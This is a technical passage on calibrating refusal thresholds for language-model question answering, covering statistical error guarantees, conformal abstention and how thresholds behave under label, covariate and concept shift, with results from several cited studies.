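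When the developer requires a certain accuracy, it's important to check every candidate threshold. Accuracy on answered questions falls from 100% to 75% as the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.86, then climbs back to 83.3% at 0.71. A developer who lowered the threshold until accuracy first fell below 80% would settle on 0.90, where the model answers three questions, and miss 0.71, where it answers six and still meets the requirement.

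A fixed refusal rate can be set using confidence scores without labels. It suits a company whose staff can handle 40% of questions, but it doesn't limit errors among the 60% the model answers.

Ten labels are too few for any of these objectives. Suppose the answer that scored 0.86 was correct but was marked wrong because its wording differed from the reference answer. Correcting that one grade moves the S_aware threshold from 0.90 to 0.71 and the threshold for 80% accuracy from 0.71 to 0.20, where the model answers every question.

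The validation set can also leave the threshold undetermined. No answer scored between 0.20 and 0.52, so thresholds of 0.21 and 0.52 make the same number of refusal errors. But a new answer that scores 0.3 would pass the first threshold and not the second. Larger validation sets shrink these gaps, except when the score takes only a few values, as stated confidence often does.

Feng and colleagues criticize tuning a threshold on a held-out set because they think it could make refusal work less well in other domains. They propose two methods that don't use a tuned threshold. In one, several models or differently prompted copies of one model comment on the answer, and a judge model decides whether to refuse. In the other, the model sees passages written in support of alternative answers, and the system refuses if the model changes its answer in most cases. Across three models and four datasets,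 one of these methods did best in nine of the 12 combinations. Tuned thresholds were sometimes competitive. For ChatGPT on MMLU, a threshold on self-consistency led to the right decision for 74.3% of questions, compared with 72.6% for the better of the new methods.

### Certifying an error limit

A system that answered 50 validation questions and got two wrong has an observed error rate of 4%, but its true error rate on questions of this kind could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson bound is an upper limit on the true rate. For n answers with k mistakes, it is the value b that solves

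Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j answers out of n. The left side is the probability that a system with a true error rate of b makes k mistakes or fewer. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If many developers each drew their own validation set and calculated the bound for the same threshold, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true error rate.

With no mistakes, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To certify an error rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence, we need 0.9ⁿ to be no greater than 0.05. For 28 answers, 0.9²⁸ is 0.052, and for 29 it is 0.047. The system must therefore answer at least 29 validation questions without a mistake. Each mistake raises the number needed:

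| Mistakes | Answers needed to certify 10% error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 4 | 89 |
| 5 | 103 |

Only answered questions count toward the sample, so at 20% coverage the developer needs about 145 labelled questions to get 29 answers. Certifying a stricter error limit of 5% takes 59 answers without a mistake, and certifying 1% takes 299.

It takes far fewer labels to find a threshold that probably helps than to guarantee a low error rate. In the ten-question example, the threshold of 0.90 let through three answers, all of them right, but the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its error rate is 63%. The threshold of 0.71 let through six answers, one of them wrong, and its bound is 58%. Plaut and colleagues got useful thresholds from 20 labels, but even 20 correct answers in a row would only lower the bound to 13.9%.

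Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. This bound is easier to calculate but much looser. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes 150 answers with no mistakes, compared with 29 for Clopper-Pearson.

### Trying many thresholds

The requirement of 29 answers applies to a threshold that the developer fixed before looking at the labels. If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes, the confidence is lower than 95%. Suppose 20 candidates all have true error rates just above 10%, so each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. Neighbouring thresholds let through mostly the same answers, so the real chance would be lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

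The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so each needs 57 answers without a mistake instead of 29. With a grid of 1,001 candidates, each needs 95.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests with a binary search. They start in the middle of the sorted scores. If the bound on the error rate there is below the limit, they try a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. For 5,000 labelled examples the search takes 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13.

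They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ set at 0.001. For an error limit of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92%. For a limit of 5%, it answered 96.0% with an error rate of 4.86%. The test error stayed within all six limits they tried, and coverage on the test images was always within 0.4 percentage points of coverage on the images used to choose the threshold.

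*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) objects that a binary search may not find a threshold that meets the limit. The search relies on the error rate falling steadily as the threshold rises, and the ten-question example shows that it may not. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure also reports a bound for the threshold it ends on, but they acknowledge that with a poor score this bound can be far from the target. A developer should therefore check the reported bound before assuming that the limit holds. Another weakness is that their proof treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the labels to decide which one to test next.

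*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to test many thresholds without dividing δ among them. The method, called fixed sequence testing, tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. Each threshold has a p-value, the probability of seeing this few mistakes or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ. For answers graded right or wrong, this is the same as having a Clopper-Pearson bound within the limit.

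This works because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is over the limit passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ. Later bad thresholds don't add to this risk, because the procedure reaches them only if the first one has passed. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same rule to recommendations, starting with small sets of items and enlarging them until a test fails.

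The order must not depend on the labels used for the tests. The obvious order for a confidence threshold is from strictest to most lenient, but the strictest thresholds let through too few answers to pass. With a limit of 10%, a threshold that lets through only three answers fails even if all three are correct, and testing ends there. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this in an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by leaving out thresholds at which the model answered fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images.

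A more general solution is to split the labelled data. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an object detector with three thresholds that affect one another, but it also works for a single threshold. The developer uses the first half of the questions to pick promising thresholds and order them from most to least likely to pass, and uses the second half only for the tests. Because the labels in the second half did not influence the order, the developer can run each test at the full δ.

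Suppose the first half suggests testing 0.90, then 0.85, then 0.80, and the second half gives these invented results for a limit of 10%:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.85 | 90 | 4 | 0.047 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 7 | 0.078 |

With δ = 0.05, thresholds 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so the developer uses 0.85. The 0.80 threshold fails even though its observed error rate is 5.8%, because 120 answers are not enough to rule out a true rate of 10%. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be below 0.017. Only 0.90 would pass, so the system would answer 60 questions instead of 90.

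Splitting the labelled questions leaves fewer in each half, so a developer with 60 might have too few in the second half to certify anything. The developer could then use all 60 to choose a threshold and go without a certificate.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple tests by limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the refused ones. Raising the threshold can only remove wrong answers, so this rate never rises, while accuracy on answered questions can rise or fall.

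Their method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use a labelled sample to give guarantees without assumptions about how the model works. For n labelled questions and a limit of α, it selects the lowest threshold for which

(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where w is again the number of wrong answers shown. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next question as if the system were going to answer it wrongly. In the ten-question example, a limit of 20% allows one wrong answer, since 2/11 is about 18%, and a threshold of 0.71 satisfies this. A limit of 10% allows none and requires a threshold of 0.90. Ten questions can't support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%, so the system would then have to refuse everything.

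A limit on errors as a share of all questions can be much weaker than it sounds. If a system answers 20% of questions and 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, half the answers users see are wrong. In the earlier test of 1,000 questions, the 120 wrong answers amount to 12% of all questions but 29% of the answers shown. This limit suits a developer who cares about the total number of errors better than one whose users need to trust each answer.

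The guarantee is also an average over the possible validation sets, so some sets will lead to a threshold with more errors than the limit and others to one with fewer. By itself, an average error rate of 10% only implies that at most one validation set in five produces a threshold with an error rate of 50% or more. For this reason, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that hold with a stated confidence, like those based on Clopper-Pearson.

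The experiments used Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, and compared two confidence scores. For the match score, the model wrote a main answer and ten more answers to the same question, then estimated how many of the ten matched the main one. The other score was the log-probability of the main answer. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the experiments used 3,200 labelled questions and a 10% limit on wrong answers. With the match score, the system refused 11.7% of the test questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. With log-probability, it refused 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

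With small validation sets, the refusal rate depended heavily on the exact number of labels. Using the match score and the same 10% limit, the average refusal rates were:

| Labelled questions | Wrong answers the rule allows | Refused | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 15 | 0 | 49.5% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 1 | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 1 | 31.3% | 4.5% |
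| 30 | 2 | 11.7% | 8.8% |

This pattern follows from the formula, which allows no wrong answers on either 10 or 15 questions. Avoiding mistakes on 15 questions takes a higher threshold than on 10. At 20 questions the formula allows one wrong answer, so the threshold can come down again. The average error stayed below 10% in every row, so the guarantee held, but adding five labels could have made a developer's system refuse several times as often.

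These guarantees assume the grades are correct, but automatic graders make mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers from each dataset by hand. A rule that counted how many words of the reference answer appeared in the model's answer made no mistakes on TriviaQA, but it made 13 on Temporal Sequences, where the model often wrote long explanations. For Temporal Sequences, they instead used Gemini Pro to rate how similar the two answers were, and set the cut-off for a match so that only four mistakes remained. By their calculation, the true error rate could be up to 1 percentage point higher than the measured one on TriviaQA and up to 5 points higher on Temporal Sequences, so a certified limit of 10% there could mean a true error rate of up to 15%.

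### Refinements from 2026

Recent work has mostly returned to limiting the error rate among answered questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) combines the Clopper-Pearson bound with the Bonferroni correction. The developer fixes a grid of K thresholds before seeing any calibration results and calculates each threshold's bound at a level of δ/K. Among the thresholds whose bounds are within the limit, the developer keeps the one at which the model answers the most questions. If none passes, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. Each threshold is tested separately, so one failure doesn't end the search as it would in fixed sequence testing.

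The pseudocode in their paper differs from the method they prove correct. It tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and calculates each bound at δ instead of δ/K. Because this doesn't correct for trying many thresholds, the proof would not apply if a developer copied the pseudocode.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) examines a shortcut from earlier the same year called linear expectation constraints (LEC). LEC keeps a running total as the threshold falls. For an error-rate limit of α, each correct answer subtracts α from the total and each wrong answer adds 1 − α. The total is zero or less exactly when the observed error rate is within the limit. LEC picks the lowest threshold at which the total is −1 or less, which leaves a small safety margin. In the ten-question example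 with a 20% limit, the total never falls below −0.6, so LEC would refuse every question.

This margin is not always enough. Wang and colleagues constructed a population of questions whose scores fall into four bands, and calculated that with 25 labelled questions and a limit of 20%, LEC's exact error rate among answered questions is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it occurs with independent questions from a single source, so it disproves the claimed guarantee. The total goes up and down as the threshold falls, and picking the last point at which it looks good enough favours thresholds that happened to do well on the labelled questions.

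To fix this, they first use one set of labels to certify a strict threshold whose error rate is well below the limit. They then use a second set to lower the threshold, but only enough to let through a limited number of additional answers. In the better of their two versions, the strict threshold's error rate is far enough below the limit that the lowered threshold would still meet the limit even if all the additional answers were wrong.

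The experiments covered four Qwen models and three datasets, with 100 random splits of the data. The table gives that version's coverage for Qwen2.5-32B with a 20% limit, followed by the error rate among answered questions.

| Dataset | LEC | Strict threshold only | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 99.96% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.9% / 4.7% | 93.3% / 2.6% | 99.9% / 4.7% |
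| TriviaQA | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |

On CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), the repaired method refused more than a fifth of the questions, although the system could have answered nearly all of them and stayed within the limit. On TriviaQA, its coverage was less than two percentage points higher than the strict threshold's, and with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B it answered only 0.4% of the questions.

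Wang and colleagues also report that Learn then Test, a method from 2021, let the model answer more questions than their own method did in 51 of 60 comparisons, with three ties. The guarantee from Learn then Test is also stronger in one respect, because it covers the particular threshold the developer ends up with, while theirs covers the average over thresholds from many possible final calibration sets. On this evidence, developers have little reason to prefer the newer method.

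### What all the guarantees assume

The methods differ in how they handle chance, but they all rely on the validation questions being representative of future ones. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the questions is equally probable, so a new question could just as well have been one of the validation questions. Random draws from a single pool meet this condition, but questions from TriviaQA followed by questions from users of a medical chatbot do not.

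In most experiments, researchers shuffle one dataset and divide it into validation and test questions, which makes the two parts exchangeable. The close agreement on CIFAR-10 between the guaranteed and measured error rates is therefore evidence that the statistics are right, but not that the same limit would hold for photographs from another source. Even without a change of domain, an unlucky validation set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, because the guarantee holds with only 95% confidence.

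The Clopper-Pearson bound also needs the questions to be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Dong and Shinnou say they assume exchangeability, but their proof uses independence. This matters when a validation set contains many versions of the same question. Correct answers to 29 paraphrases of one question about the capital of Australia are weaker evidence than correct answers to 29 independent questions.

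The system has to stay the same as well. Dong and Shinnou require the model and its decoding settings to be fixed. The prompt must also be fixed, since it can change both the answers and their scores. The grading standard must stay the same too. If the developer counted any answer that contained the reference answer as correct, the certified error rate applies only under that rule, and a user who expects a complete and precise answer may find more errors.

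A developer who replaces the model or rewrites the prompt can keep the validation questions, but has to run the model on them again, grade the new answers and choose a new threshold. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the developer needs labelled questions of those kinds to check whether the threshold still works.

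## What must stay the same for a threshold to transfer

Whether a threshold transfers depends on what changes between the two domains and on what the developer tuned the threshold to do. If the only change is that the model knows fewer of the answers, the threshold that maximises S_aware can still be the best, but a threshold based on how harmful errors are becomes too low. If low scores become more common but each score is as reliable as before, the harm-based threshold stays right, while the best threshold for S_aware changes. Other changes in what the scores mean can make both thresholds wrong.

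### Coverage and accuracy from three numbers

Let b be the base accuracy, and let K and U now stand for K_aware and U_aware instead of numbers of questions. Known questions make up a share b of the total, and the system answers a share K of them. Unknown questions make up the other 1 − b, and the system wrongly answers a share 1 − U of those. Therefore

coverage = b·K + (1 − b)(1 − U),

accuracy on answered questions = b·K / coverage.

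The formulas also work in reverse, which helps when a paper reports only coverage and accuracy. Suppose a system answers 32% of questions and gets half of them right. If its base accuracy is 20%, K and U are both 80%. If its base accuracy is 40%, K is only 40% and U is 73%. The system refuses few of the questions it knows in the first case and most of them in the second, but we need the base accuracy to tell which case applies.

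### Only base accuracy falls

Suppose K and U are both 80% in the old and new domains, but base accuracy falls from 60% in the old domain to 20% in the new one. The last column gives points per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses L = 3 points.

| Base accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 86% | +24 |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | −32 |

The system still answers 80% of the known questions, so the rise in refusal rate from 44% to 68% isn't over-refusal. Accuracy falls because there are now four unknown questions for every known one, and the system still answers a fifth of the unknown ones.

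Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector built when 0.1% of patients had the disease and used during an outbreak. Pneumonia becomes more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray. They prove that any fixed rule applied to the inputs keeps the same success and error rates within each class. For refusal, the two classes are known and unknown questions, and the rule is "answer if the score reaches the threshold", so K and U don't change.

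One result from Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They tuned a Min-Prob threshold for Llama2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA and used it on Natural Questions. K fell from 91.6% to 88.1% and U from 44.5% to 43.4%, while base accuracy fell from 52.0% to 21.9%. By the formulas above, accuracy on answered questions fell from 64% to 30%. If K and U had stayed the same, it would still have fallen to 32%.

Although K and U stay the same, each score now means something different. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the new probability from Bayes' rule. The result is simplest in odds, where a probability p has odds p/(1 − p):

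new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)],

where b′ is the new base accuracy. A fall from 60% to 20% takes the odds of a known question from 1.5 to 0.25, so the odds at every score shrink by a factor of six. A score that meant 75%, or odds of 3, now means odds of 0.5, or 33%.

For L = 3, the cost formula still requires a 75% chance of being correct. In the new domain, an answer reaches that chance at old odds of 18, or an old score of about 0.95. A developer who keeps the threshold at 0.75 will show some answers that lose 1.67 points each on average.

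The best S_aware threshold doesn't move, because S_aware depends only on K and U, which are the same in both domains at any given threshold. This is consistent with the earlier result that, with a calibrated score, the best S_aware threshold equals the base accuracy. In the old domain that threshold was 0.6. In the new domain a score of 0.6 means a 20% chance of being correct, which is the new base accuracy, so 0.6 is still the best threshold for the unadjusted score.

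In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) created label shifts in 30 medical image tasks. They tuned their decision rules on test sets with equal numbers of each class, then resampled other images to make one class up to ten times as common as another. Calibration generally got worse as the imbalance grew. On the 24 two-class tasks, the tuned cut-offs were no longer best for measures that depend on class frequencies. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes as S_aware does, was unaffected.

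A threshold can fail on a new domain even if the score was calibrated on the old one. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used labelled questions to convert the self-grading scores of 12 versions of small open models into probabilities, then applied a cost-based threshold of 0.75. With labels from TriviaQA, the systems answered 29% of PopQA questions on average and did worse than if they had refused everything. With labels from PopQA, they were too cautious on TriviaQA. When the labels came from the same mixture of both datasets as the test questions, the systems answered 17% of the questions with 82% accuracy, slightly better than refusing everything. A lower base accuracy on PopQA would explain both failures, although other differences between the datasets may have contributed.

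### Low scores become more common

Suppose the scores are calibrated in both domains and every answer scores either 0.9 or 0.6. The threshold is 0.5, so the system shows them all. If half the answers score 0.9, accuracy is 75%. If only 10% score 0.9, accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%.

For L = 1, the threshold of 0.5 is still the best choice. An answer scored 0.6 earns 0.2 points on average wherever it comes from, and refusing it earns nothing. But a developer who promised users 75% accuracy has broken that promise. To keep it with a threshold on this score, the system would have to refuse every answer scored 0.6, which would reduce its coverage to 10%.

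Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input does not. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, traces the term to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a study of how to estimate the size of a class from a classifier's scores, explains why thresholds are vulnerable to this shift. Every item above the threshold is counted as positive, but items just above it are less likely to actually be positive than items far above it. The error rate therefore changes when the proportions of near and far items change.

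With a calibrated score, the S_aware threshold follows base accuracy, which in this example is 75% in the old domain and 63% in the new one. An answer scored 0.7 would be below the best threshold in the old domain and above it in the new one.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a promised error limit still holds when the share of hard questions increases. They chose thresholds intended to keep the error rate among answered questions within 10%, with 95% confidence. On ARC-Challenge, with three small open models and no change in the mix of questions, the measured error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of random splits. This is more than the intended 5%, probably in part because they tried 100 thresholds on each calibration set without correcting for it. When they changed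 the proportions of easy, medium and hard questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own score, so changing the proportions of easy and hard questions made some scores more common without changing how likely an answer with a given score was to be correct. This is close to a pure covariate shift. The thresholds also failed when they defined difficulty by another model's scores.

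A threshold can still roughly meet its target error rate on a new dataset. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a study of long factual answers, set thresholds on the LongFact benchmark for a range of target error rates, then applied them to another benchmark, FactScore. The error rates on FactScore were broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones, but the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on LongFact.

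Covariate shift can also cause problems for even a cost-based threshold if few validation answers scored near it. If hardly any answers in the old domain scored between 0.3 and 0.5, a badly placed threshold in that range has little effect there, but it could matter a great deal in a new domain where a third of the answers fall in that range.

### The same score means something else

Under label shift, the accuracy that corresponds to a given score changes by an amount that Bayes' rule can predict. In other cases, it changes for reasons unrelated to how many questions the model can answer. Kamath and colleagues found that a score of 0.6 corresponded to about 80% accuracy in-domain and 45% out-of-domain, and either kind of change could have caused this gap.

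If answers with a given score are correct less often than before, as could happen in a domain full of popular misconceptions, the old threshold leads to too few refusals. It leads to too many if those answers are correct more often. This could happen with Prod-Prob when the new answers are longer, since longer answers get lower scores.

The Prod-Prob example resembles what Storkey calls domain shift, a change in how something is measured. His example is a company that develops pattern recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use with other cameras. If longer answers cut every score in half, the developer could halve the threshold and get the same decisions.

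Both faults can occur together if the new domain contains more than one kind of question. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.7:

| Kind of question | Score | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are long titles | 0.5 | 400 | 100 | Refuse |
| Common misconceptions | 0.9 | 200 | 300 | Answer |

The system refuses 400 of the 600 questions it can answer correctly and answers 300 of the 400 it can't. K is 33% and U is 25%, so S_aware is 29%, much worse than the 50% it would get by always answering. The refusal rate still looks unremarkable at 50%, because the excess refusals on questions it can answer mostly offset the missing refusals on questions it can't.

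A change in the relationship between inputs and labels is usually called concept shift, but the formal definition is narrower. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) restates a widely used taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Applied to confidence scores, concept shift means either that the distribution of scores is the same but accuracy at a given score has changed, or that base accuracy is the same but the distribution of scores for known or unknown questions has changed. If everything changes at once, the taxonomy calls it "other shift". Two real datasets will usually differ in both base accuracy and the distribution of scores, so many real transfers are probably "other shift".

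After a label shift, a developer who knows the new base accuracy can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that concept shift is generally harder to adapt to because the relationship between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

### Which objectives survive which change

In this table, "stays best" means that no other threshold on the same score would do better on that objective in the new domain. The results may still be much worse than in the old domain.

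| Objective | Label shift | Covariate shift | Other changes in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest refusal errors | Moves | Stays best | No guarantee |
| Best score with a penalty of L | Moves | Stays best | No guarantee |
| Highest S_aware | Stays best | Moves | No guarantee |
| Most coverage at a required accuracy | Moves | Moves | No guarantee |
| Limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions | Moves | Moves | No guarantee |
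| Fixed refusal rate | Moves | Moves | Stays right if the distribution of scores is the same |

Minimising refusal errors is a cost-based objective with L = 1. The limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions comes from conformal abstention. In the example where base accuracy fell from 60% to 20%, that share rose from 8% to 16%.

A developer can check the refusal rate without labels, and it normally transfers well when nothing has changed. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of models that abandon an answer partway through their reasoning, repeatedly split test sets in half, set a threshold on one half to produce a target refusal rate, and measured the rate on the other. The measured rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average in every setting. A much larger difference in a new domain would suggest that the distribution of scores has changed. But a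 threshold can be wrong even when the refusal rate stays the same, as with the titles and misconceptions.

### Why scores alone cannot identify the change

Label shift and covariate shift can produce the same distribution of scores. Suppose that in the old domain half the answers scored 0.9, half scored 0.6, and both scores were calibrated. In a new domain, 30% of answers score 0.9 and 70% score 0.6. If this is covariate shift, base accuracy in the new domain is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69%.

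If the change is a label shift, 60% of known questions and 20% of unknown questions still score 0.9, as in the old domain. Since 30% of all the new questions score 0.9, base accuracy must be only 25% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%). An answer scored 0.9 would then be correct half the time, and one scored 0.6 only one time in seven. For L = 1, the developer should show the answers scored 0.6 under a covariate shift and refuse them under a label shift.

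*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Lipton and colleagues likewise say that we cannot correct a classifier without new labels unless we assume something about what has stayed the same. The data can still sometimes rule out label shift as the only change. In the example above, label shift alone cannot bring the share of answers scoring 0.9 below 20%, so if only 10% score 0.9 in a new domain, something else must have changed.

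*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a change can also fit both definitions. Suppose a score is always 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. When base accuracy falls, the scores within each class stay the same, as in a label shift, and each score still implies the same probability that the answer is correct, as in a covariate shift. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would still separate all the correct answers from the wrong ones.

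The kind of shift also depends on whether we treat the question or the score as the input. With greedy decoding and fixed reference answers, a model's answer to a particular question is right or wrong whichever dataset the question appears in, so changing datasets is a covariate shift if the input is the full text of the question. But a refusal threshold uses only the score, and Tasche shows that covariate shift can be lost when we reduce the inputs to something simpler. We can be sure of preserving it only if the score captures everything about the question that helps predict whether the answer is correct. The same reduction always preserves label shift.

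For example, suppose that among answers scored 0.8, the model is right on 90% of the history questions and 30% of the questions about misconceptions. If the two kinds of question are equally common, answers scored 0.8 are right 60% of the time. If nine in ten are about misconceptions, they are right 36% of the time. A change in the mix of subjects can therefore change the threshold needed for a given accuracy, even when the model's answer and score for each question stay the same.

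### A misplaced threshold or a weaker ranking

A transferred threshold can perform badly because it is too high or too low for the new domain, or because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did. A new threshold fixes only the first problem. To find out how much each problem contributes, the developer needs labels from the new domain to compare the transferred threshold with a retuned one.

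For the titles and misconceptions, with L = 1, the transferred threshold of 0.7 scores 200 − 300 = −100 points. Retuning lowers the threshold to 0.5, so the system answers everything and scores 600 − 400 = +200. With a perfect ranking, it could score 600. The transferred threshold scores 700 points below that, with 300 points lost to the threshold's position and 400 to the ranking.

Changes in K and U can sometimes show whether the ranking has got worse. If K falls and U rises, the threshold may just be too strict for the new scores, but the ranking may also have got worse. If both fall, the ranking must have got worse, at least around that threshold, because with the old ranking, a threshold lenient enough to let through more unknown questions would have let through at least as many known ones as before. Even then, a different threshold might do better in the new domain, so the developer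 still has to retune it.

Comparing the retuned threshold's results with those from the old domain is less informative, because the new questions may also be harder. For L = 3, even the best threshold will usually earn fewer points when the model knows fewer answers. Label shift alone doesn't change S_aware or AUROC, so they avoid this problem.

Covariate shift can lower the AUROC even when answers with a given score are right as often as before. If answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time and answers scored 0.6 are right 60% of the time, the AUROC is 70% when the two scores are equally common. It falls to 56% when 90% of the answers score 0.6, because most pairs of right and wrong answers then have the same score. A lower AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the model has become overconfident or that its scores are less trustworthy.

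In practice, low accuracy and weak ranking often occur together. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) used models' confidence to predict which of their answers were wrong on a range of prediction tasks. The AUROC ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to nearly 0.9, and tended to be higher on tasks where the model performed better. Moving to a harder domain is therefore likely to involve more than a pure label shift, and retuning the threshold may recover only part of the loss.

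The developer should choose the retuned threshold on one part of the new labels and compare it with the original threshold on the rest. Otherwise the retuned one may look better only by chance.

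## A threshold set on TriviaQA, applied to Natural Questions and PopQA

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tuned refusal thresholds for two Llama 2 models on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to Natural Questions and PopQA. With a Min-Prob threshold, the smaller model refused 64.5% of the questions on TriviaQA and 87.3% on Natural Questions, while the accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 79% to 44%. Accuracy fell mostly because the model knew fewer of the answers. The threshold was also too strict to maximize S_aware on Natural Questions. The evidence of a misplaced threshold is much weaker for PopQA and for the larger model.

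### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested Llama2-Chat-7B and Llama2-Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023. They had the models answer in short phrases, using greedy decoding, and computed Min-Prob, Fst-Prob and Prod-Prob for each answer. For each model and score, they picked the threshold with the highest S_aware on labelled questions from TriviaQA's training set, then applied that threshold to 2,000 test questions from each of the three datasets. Each cell below gives the percentages for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, in that order.

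| Model and score | K_aware | U_aware | S_aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Min-Prob | 61.8 / 33.4 / 57.7 | 86.2 / 91.4 / 89.3 | 74.0 / 62.4 / 73.5 |
| 7B, Fst-Prob | 74.6 / 51.5 / 65.1 | 69.8 / 79.1 / 82.6 | 72.2 / 65.3 / 73.9 |
| 7B, Prod-Prob | 66.0 / 39.8 / 61.0 | 84.7 / 90.2 / 87.7 | 75.3 / 65.0 / 74.4 |
| 13B, Min-Prob | 91.6 / 88.1 / 84.6 | 44.5 / 43.4 / 57.2 | 68.1 / 65.8 / 70.9 |
| 13B, Fst-Prob | 92.9 / 90.6 / 87.4 | 34.1 / 30.7 / 51.0 | 63.5 / 60.7 / 69.2 |
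| 13B, Prod-Prob | 90.6 / 85.8 / 84.9 | 50.9 / 50.2 / 59.3 | 70.7 / 68.0 / 72.1 |

On every dataset, every threshold gave an S_aware above the 50% that comes from never refusing. From TriviaQA to Natural Questions, S_aware fell by 7 to 12 points for the 7B model and by 2 to 3 points for the 13B model. With samples of this size, a difference of up to about 3 points between datasets could be chance. On PopQA, the 7B model's S_aware stayed within 2 points of its TriviaQA value, and the 13B model's rose whichever of the three scores was used.

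Chen and colleagues' thresholds on stated confidence did poorly on TriviaQA and slightly better on the new datasets. The 7B model's S_aware was 55.1% on TriviaQA, 56.3% on Natural Questions and 57.4% on PopQA. The corresponding scores for the 13B model were 64.4%, 67.3% and 66.3%.

The researchers don't report the threshold values, but average scores in a later version of Chen and colleagues' paper, from August 2025, narrow the range for the 7B model's Min-Prob. The wrong TriviaQA answers that passed averaged 0.96, so the threshold is at most 0.96. The known questions that the system refused averaged 0.68, so it is at least 0.68.

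### Refusal and accuracy on each dataset

The paper doesn't report refusal rates or accuracies on answered questions for these thresholds, but both can be calculated from K_aware, U_aware and the base accuracies. The last two columns of this table were calculated from the published Min-Prob results.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy if it never refuses | Refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
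| 7B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 64.5% | 78.7% |
| 7B | Natural Questions | 16.6% | 87.3% | 43.6% |
| 7B | PopQA | 21.7% | 79.1% | 59.9% |
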